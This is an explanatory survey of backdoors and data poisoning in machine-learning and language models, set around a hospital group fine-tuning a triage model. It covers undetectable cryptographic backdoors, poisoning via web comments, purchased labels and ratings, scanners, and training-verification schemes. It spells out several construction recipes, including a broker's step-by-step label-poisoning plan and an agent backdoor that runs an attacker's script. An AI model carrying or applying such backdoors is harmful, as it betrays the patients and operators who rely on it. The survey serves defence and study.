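*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer can return a backdoored model that passes the user's test. In the paper's set-up, the user specifies the number and type of layers, and accepts the returned weights if they score well enough on a private test set. The trainer can do anything it likes during training, including planting a backdoor. The score stays high because no example in the test set contains the trigger that activates the backdoor.

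The first experiment used a model that reads handwritten digits, with one or a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. The model misread more than 99% of the marked digits in the way the trainer intended. On ordinary digits its error rate was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of an honestly trained model. The second experiment used a model trained on US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The model classified 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained model. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

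Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs bearing the trigger. When they amplified the part of the original network that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs bearing the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary ones. A model without the backdoor scored 72.7% on ordinary signs, so a user might well have attributed the 4.4-point shortfall to chance.

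Gu and colleagues planted these backdoors by adding marked images to the training data, which a dishonest data provider could do too. A trainer also draws the random numbers used in training and can edit the finished weights directly. It can sometimes use this control to make a backdoor that no practical test will find.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings, even a good detector cannot find a backdoor. Researchers had spent years inventing backdoors and detectors in turn without knowing whether a good enough detector would always succeed. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could then secretly sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling applicants which trivial details to change so that the model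 always approves their loans.

In this definition, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Efficient algorithms exclude methods that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible key. The result depends on whether the customer has query access, which only allows sending inputs and reading the answers, or full access, which also includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

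The construction for query access uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets a phone check that an update really comes from its manufacturer. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but nobody can forge a new one without the secret key, even after seeing many genuine ones. The trainer proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest classifier h.
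2. It adds a small checking circuit containing the public key, which runs alongside h.
3. The circuit treats one part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature s.
4. If s is not a valid signature of m, the model gives h's normal answer. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer has chosen.

To trigger the backdoor, the trainer signs m and writes the signature into details nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

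If a customer found an input on which the backdoored model and h disagree, that input would contain a valid signature, which the customer would have forged without the secret key. Any successful test would therefore break the signature scheme. This proof works for every kind of model and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Because the signatures can't be forged, a customer who catches several triggered inputs still can't make another.

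With full access, the customer might notice the extra circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave a different construction for this case, which works for a simpler kind of model called random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and leaves them alone, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector k. It then draws vectors that look just as random, except that gᵢ·k always falls very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn:

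cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + k) + bᵢ)) ≈ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + π) = −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term changes sign, so the sum does too, and the answer flips regardless of the weights that training produced. The trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. To detect this, the customer would have to find the hidden direction k, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction works for another type of network with a single hidden layer, and relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. These backdoors are easier to copy than signature-based ones, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to get k.

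The hospital group's language model has dozens of layers and started from pre-trained weights, so the full-access proof doesn't cover it. The 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which tries to apply the idea to pre-trained classifiers with many layers, points out. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends full-access undetectability to any network, but only if an honest trainer would also have scrambled the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. A customer expecting an ordinary file of weights would also notice the scrambling.

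The signature result is more relevant because a customer whose tuned model stays on the provider's servers has only query access, meaning it can only send the model reports and read the answers. Downloading the model and training it a little further might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it behaves identically but further gradient-based training leaves every weight unchanged. The hospital group would at least notice that its extra training had no effect.

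A data provider that can influence the model only through labels does not have this power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with full access, and with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can recover the rule behind such a backdoor by rerunning the attacker's own procedure. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the backdoored models applied a learnable trigger rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Neither attacker nor defender did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. In practice, the defender's problem is obtaining examples of the trigger.

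### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, asked whether a customer could clean a model without first checking it for tampering. Their idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, and someone needs x + y. They pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it goes wrong at most about 45% of the time. If they repeat this many times with a new u each time, the majority answer is almost certainly right. This works even if an attacker has corrupted the program's answer to x + y, because the user never requests that sum directly.

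This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer at one point to the answers at others. Whatever the model predicts must have such a structure too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their results for quantities close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for some yes-or-no questions, including those that a shallow decision tree can answer. The results require no assumptions about the model, so they hold even if the trainer designed it maliciously. But there is no reason to think that the urgency of a radiology report is such a simple function of its text, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their work as preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models.

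A simpler defense is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This protects against triggers that change the input very slightly. But a trainer who expects this defense can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the targeted one.

### Searching language models for backdoors

The impossibility proofs describe what a very capable trainer could do. A less careful one may leave traces, and researchers have become much better at finding them. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it runs the model without retraining it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models whose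 backdoor made them write insecure code, which looks different each time, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, a range that would include the hospital group's model.

But thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all thirteen. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a scanner that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them fixed this. A customer may not know what settings the trainer used, so a scanner tuned to one training recipe could raise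 false alarms about an honest service.

Other detection methods have had partial success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", which would give an investigator a good lead, but none of them set off the backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) instead checks a model's answers as it produces them. It achieved 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, but was tested on only one backdoored model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separates triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly by looking at internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers.

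In these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly with a fixed word, phrase or pattern as the trigger. A signature-based trigger is different for every input, so a scanner has no single phrase to find. A trainer who knows which scanner the customer uses can also adjust the backdoor until the scanner misses it. Scanning is still worthwhile for the hospital group, since it costs little and a positive result would be a serious warning, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a skilled and determined trainer hasn't planted a backdoor.

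### Tampering with the order of the data

A trainer can do damage without altering a single example, label or line of the training algorithm. It only has to choose the order in which the model sees the batches. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two batches at the starting weights w, and η is the learning rate. Training on batch 1 and then batch 2 gives approximately

w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

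where H₂ describes how the second batch's gradient changes as the weights move. In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. The difference is tiny because η is small, and in a random order such differences largely cancel out. If someone arranges thousands of batches on purpose, they can add up.

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) ordered clean training data by the size of the model's error, for example from lowest to highest. One image classifier trained this way reached only 10.7% accuracy, about 80 percentage points below normal training and hardly better than guessing among ten classes. The effect varied a great deal, and with other data and settings accuracy fell by less than two points.

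A customer would notice a collapse in accuracy, but a subtler version of the attack would be much harder to spot. In this version, the trainer picks clean examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch, and so teaches the model a behaviour the trainer has chosen. To rule this out, the customer has to control the order of the examples as well as the data, for instance by requiring the trainer to derive the order from an agreed random seed, the number that starts a random number generator.

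### Checking the training itself

Examining the finished model can't establish whether the trainer tampered with the training, so the customer may want evidence of how the trainer made it. Hardware attestation can identify the software that ran. The other approaches rely on logs, repeated computation or mathematical proof.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that the trainer keep a log of regular checkpoints, the batches used between them, fingerprints of the data and the training settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the result with the log. To save work, the verifier repeats only some intervals, mainly those in which the weights changed most.

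The two results rarely match exactly, even when the trainer is honest. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently. Over a whole training run, these small differences can lead to different weights. Jia and colleagues' verifier therefore accepts any result within a set distance of the logged one.

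Forgers can exploit this tolerance. Within months, other researchers had found ways to fake a log with less computation than training takes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), written partly by the scheme's inventors, presented forgeries that took even less computation and worked against different versions of the check. A forger can fill the log with steps so small that they always stay within the tolerance, and add a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to repeat. *OVIG* (2026) tries to make the tolerance harder to abuse by comparing gradients instead of only the distance between end points.

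*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. The trainer must commit to its random seed in advance, so it can't search for a convenient one later. The verifier also tests whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the batches logged just before it, as models briefly do on examples they have just seen. If it doesn't, the log is probably false. These checks caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning, but they are better at confirming that the trainer used the declared data than at ruling out extra data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that this kind of check could not reliably detect added examples, which is a serious gap because a backdoor may need very few.

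The tolerance becomes unnecessary if every machine gets exactly the same result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a software library that forces different processors to add numbers in the same order. The paper uses it in a scheme with a referee, where the customer gives the same job to two companies and compares the resulting models. If the models match, the customer accepts them. Otherwise, the companies compare the fingerprints of their checkpoints to find where they first disagreed.

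In a run of 10,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, this narrows the dispute to 500 steps. The companies repeat those steps with 20 new checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 25 steps, and then to a single step. Within that step, they find the first operation where their results differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee, who can be the customer, repeats only that operation to see which company was wrong.

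The customer is certain to get the right model if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, no dispute arises to reveal it. The hospital group would also have to pay for the training twice and give its patient records to two companies, so it would gain integrity but lose some confidentiality.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the same library to train a language model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They published the data, the code, a fingerprint of every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they rely on many volunteers to check a few steps each. This kind of audit can reveal undeclared data, but it would not detect a backdoor in the published data,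 because the trainer did train on that data.

Most verifiers will check only a sample. If a trainer falsifies k steps and the verifier repeats each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a verifier repeats each step with a 1% probability, it has a 99% chance of catching a trainer who falsifies 458 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single step, which is enough to replace all the weights. The verifier should therefore also repeat the steps with the largest weight changes. *ReplayAudit* (2026) explores this for outsourced fine-tuning, using sealed records of the errors and update sizes to decide which intervals to repeat.

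Liu and Sharma repeat 1% of training steps and record a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step. They caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training data in amounts large enough for poisoning. The fast version of their system depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine. They assume that the trainer can't forge or alter what this program does, but a dishonest cloud provider with full control of the machine would have reason to try.

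Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then turns the arithmetic of each training step into equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. The customer can check the proof quickly without repeating the training or seeing the secret values.

The difficulty is producing the proof, which according to Arun and colleagues takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program itself. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work covered only simple models such as decision trees. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a fairly small image classifier, so a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove.

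This takes much less computation with adapters, because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 31 seconds per step for adapters of width 16, the same width as in the earlier hospital group example. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 87 hours, which is slow but no longer unreasonable.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves even more time by not proving the training at all. The trainer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. This stops the trainer from secretly switching models or preparing for the test. But because it tests only the finished model, a model with a BadNets-style backdoor would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

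| Scheme | What the trainer records | What the checker repeats | Cost | Largest model shown | Cheating it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-of-Learning* | Checkpoints, batches, settings | Selected intervals, approximately | Storing checkpoints, repeating part of the training | Image classifier, about 25 million weights | Forged steps within the tolerance |
| Choi and colleagues | The same, plus a committed seed | Tests on recent batches, some intervals | Storing checkpoints, some extra computing | 124 million weights in the main tests | Small amounts of added data |
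| Arun and colleagues | Fingerprints of checkpoints | One operation, if there is a dispute | At least two runs, each about 60% slower | About 1 billion | Identical cheating by every company |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Fingerprint of every step, all data and code | Any step, exactly | About 5 times slower | 1.6 billion | Backdoors in the declared data, steps nobody repeats |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints of weights and data at every step | 1% of steps | Up to 19% slower | 2 billion | A very small number of false steps, a forged recording program |
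| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Commitments and a proof for each step | Nothing, only checks the proof | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Adapters of width 8 and 16 | Backdoors in the committed data |
| Liang and colleagues | Commitment to the finished model | Nothing, only checks the proof | About 2 minutes for the largest model | 13 billion | Any backdoor the test examples do not trigger |

The random numbers used in training also need checking. Even a perfect proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the random-features backdoor, because the trainer plants it in the random numbers it draws. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the randomness, or that several parties generate it together.

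The hospital group can check the training more easily than most auditors, because it owns the training data and can repeat steps without asking anyone to reveal that data. If it writes the training code, supplies the seed and fixes the order of the batches, it can rent machines from one provider and repeat a sample of the steps elsewhere. These checks would leave the provider little room to cheat, but they would not reveal a backdoor in the downloaded starting model, since every repetition would begin from the same weights.

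None of this works with a managed service that keeps its training code secret. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as the more serious problem with verification, because verification suits a customer who buys only computing power. A customer who also pays for the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

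## How far can a data provider change the model?

A data provider can only supply examples for someone else to train on. It can't edit the weights or choose the random numbers, as a dishonest trainer can. The hospital group relies on outsiders' examples both for its starting model, which learned from web text that almost anyone could have influenced, and for its fine-tuning, which uses labels from a vendor. If it later pays people to compare the model's answers, their ratings will shape the model too.

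### Web text for pre-training

An attacker can poison a model through the web by writing documents that pair a trigger with an unwanted behaviour and putting them where a crawler, a program that copies web pages, will find them. If the documents pass the developer's filters, the model learns the pairing during training. The attacker can set off the behaviour long afterwards by getting the trigger into a prompt.

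Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could cheaply get material into a dataset. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to later downloaders. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of one such collection, LAION-400M, at about $60.

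Carlini and colleagues also considered edits to Wikipedia, but Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of most training collections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at the comment sections of ordinary websites instead. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When they replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of a published data pipeline. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

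0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, of which between 6,000 and 7,000 would have comments. Automated tools can post that many comments. The real success rate may be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and could not see every site's protection against bots. They also ruled out advertisements, which do not appear in the text that crawlers save.

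These filters screen for poor writing and foreign languages rather than poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers also consider where the text comes from, for instance by removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing copies of a page from different dates. Removing comments would not remove poison from a site the attacker owns. The hospital group can't do any of this, because the model provider chose the data long before the group downloaded the model.

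### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight set-ups in all. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each set-up and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

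Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, with perplexity rising by more than 200. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the calculation is

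13,000,000,000 × 20 = 260,000,000,000 training tokens

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the training data, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. In the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data, about 20 times their share in the largest model, but had much the same effect. A larger model is trained on more clean text but also learns from fewer examples, and these two effects may roughly cancel out.

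Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says the experiments covered "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the largest model was far smaller than frontier models, and that the result doesn't show 250 documents could teach a model to steal data.

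Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful attack. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request.

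The table gives the share of test requests for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the others are single runs.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training data | Requests that set off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
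| 4 billion | Rare characters | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare characters | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare characters | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare characters | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare characters | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |

At the smaller sizes, 250 documents also had no effect. Souly and colleagues' figure therefore applies to a simple behaviour, and an attacker who wants something more useful may need hundreds or thousands of times as many documents. The three runs with 50,000 documents are too erratic to show whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters here.

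Clean training did little to remove the stronger backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Hu and colleagues got these results with documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, such as an invented forum answer or maintenance note. When they used invented conversations that demonstrated the rule instead, the backdoor worked on only 3.2% of requests. The prose documents are hard to filter out because a plausible maintenance note doesn't look suspicious.

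Clean fine-tuning weakened a general opinion much more than a behavior tied to a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company to a rival, such as Citroen to Renault, whenever someone compared the two. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this preference was 19 percentage points above normal after pre-training but only 2.6 points above normal after clean fine-tuning. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning examples affect how a model compares things in general but never include the trigger.

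The hospital group therefore can't count on its fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the starting model, but it can limit what a backdoor could do. If the model can only answer "urgent" or "routine" and has no permission to run commands, an attacker can't use it to run a script on the hospital's network.

### Purchased examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the supplier knows who will use them. Suppose the hospital group has too few reports of rare emergencies and buys several thousand labelled ones from a data broker. A dishonest broker could proceed as follows:

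1. It chooses a harmless phrase as the trigger, such as an unusual way of describing the patient's position.
2. It adds the phrase to some urgent reports and labels them "routine".
3. It labels everything else correctly.
4. The group fine-tunes on the whole set, and the model learns that the phrase outweighs the medical findings.

Anyone who can get the phrase into a report can then move that patient down the queue. As with the BadNets backdoors, the group's ordinary tests would not reveal this.

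Adding more clean data doesn't reliably prevent a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, a hidden call to an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

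A backdoor can also require very few poisoned examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five gave an average success rate of 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 25% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 96% comes from only three runs, but the hospital group's 8-billion-parameter model is closer in size to the larger model.

The group could have a radiologist reread a random sample of the purchased reports. If 250 of 10,000 are poisoned, a sample of 100 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If only five are poisoned, the chance is about 5%. The radiologist would also have to recognize the report as poisoned, and a single "routine" label on an urgent report looks like an ordinary mistake.

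A more careful broker could poison the data using only correct labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "clean label" attack as one in which the poisoned examples must pass a human check that their labels are correct. The broker could add its phrase only to routine reports, so that the model learns to associate the phrase with routine cases. A radiologist who reread those reports would agree with every label. This attack is probably weaker, because no training example shows a report with both the phrase and an urgent finding labeled as routine.

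### Why a test purchase can mislead

A cautious buyer can still miss poisoned data after training a model on a small batch and looking for odd behaviour. A dishonest broker can send a clean batch for the test, and even a poisoned batch may seem harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that works only after someone adds clean data.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists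 alone had no such effect.

Their explanation can be written as a simple sum:

tendency to answer in German = a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the name is Michael)

In the poisoned lists, both conditions are always true, so the data determines only a + b. Training then tends to put most of the effect into a, which doesn't affect answers to ordinary questions. The clean lists, which have the same task but no German influence, force a towards zero. The effect then has to come from b, so the name alone becomes a trigger.

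Image classifiers can show the same effect. Clarke and colleagues trained a small one on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. It misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that share rose to 60.5%.

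The hospital group should therefore test a purchased batch by training one model on its own reports alone and another on its own reports mixed with the batch, in the proportions it plans to use, and comparing the two. This could reveal a general decline in performance or a bias towards one answer, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the test reports.

### Ratings that reward the model

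Suppose the hospital group also wants its model to write a one-sentence summary of each report. It is hard to say exactly what makes a good summary but easy to choose the better of two, so the group pays people to compare them. It then trains a reward model to give each summary a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring summary A to summary B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

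If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The group then trains the language model to write summaries with high scores.

A dishonest rater can change how a model summarizes reports without writing any summaries. For example, whenever a report mentions a particular scanner, the rater could choose the summary that plays down the findings. The reward model learns to give such summaries high scores, and the language model learns to write them. According to Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used poisoned ratings of this kind to plant a trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

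The poison has to pass through two rounds of learning, so the hospital group has an extra chance to catch it. The group can run the reward model on pairs of summaries that its radiologists have already ranked and check whether the scores match their rankings. This will reveal the problem only if the test pairs include reports from that scanner, so the group should choose pairs from every scanner and clinic. Having two people rate each pair would expose one dishonest rater, but not a vendor that has given all its raters the same bad instructions.

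### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A vendor may use an AI model to write or label examples because this costs less than hiring people. Cloud et al. (2025) found that such data can pass on the model's traits even when its content is unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

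Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount d, and let the matrix J describe how the model's output changes when its weights change. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, its weights move approximately in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and d is

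d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so a small step never takes the student away from a teacher that had the same starting weights, whatever the text is about.

Filters that look for signs of the trait seem to do little to stop the student from learning it. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter in the original number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the data, and the student still learned the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases of ordinary sentences, with strict checks that the meaning had not changed. Training on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference.

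Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and it usually depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one test, a student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. These findings are only mildly reassuring for the hospital group, because it trains an adapter and will probably use the same system prompt in training and in daily work.

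The need for a shared starting model may not offer protection either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to general questions and answers from a teacher model with a hidden liking for a country, person or religion. The preference passed to models from other companies. None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped it, including a filter given an exact description of the attack and a second model that rewrote every answer. Questioning the finished model sometimes revealed the preference, but less often when the model showed it only after a password.

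In this attack, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had about as strong an effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' result. The reason may be that clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger and so doesn't counteract the backdoor, whereas ordinary answers do counteract a general preference.

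Most earlier defences work only if the defender knows which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid this by fine-tuning the same starting model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each dataset changes the weights in its own way, but the trait should push them in the same direction every time. Their method calculates

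u = S⁻¹m

where m is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions that vary a lot, which mostly reflect skills. The team can then exaggerate the direction u to see what the model starts talking about, or remove it. In tests on seven new tasks, they recovered the hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance.

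The method always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs varied datasets from the same teacher, but the hospital group's vendor supplies only labelled radiology reports. A simpler precaution is to require the vendor to name any AI model it uses, so the group can question that model directly.

### Mistakes and missing records

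Suppliers also do harm without meaning to. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a fraction ε was corrupted, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Unlike the simple backdoors, this damage depends on the share of bad data. Standard theory predicts a = 2, which means that cutting the bad data to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues found values that were not whole numbers, and they show that this can happen when much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. With a smaller exponent, small amounts of bad data do more harm than the standard theory suggests.

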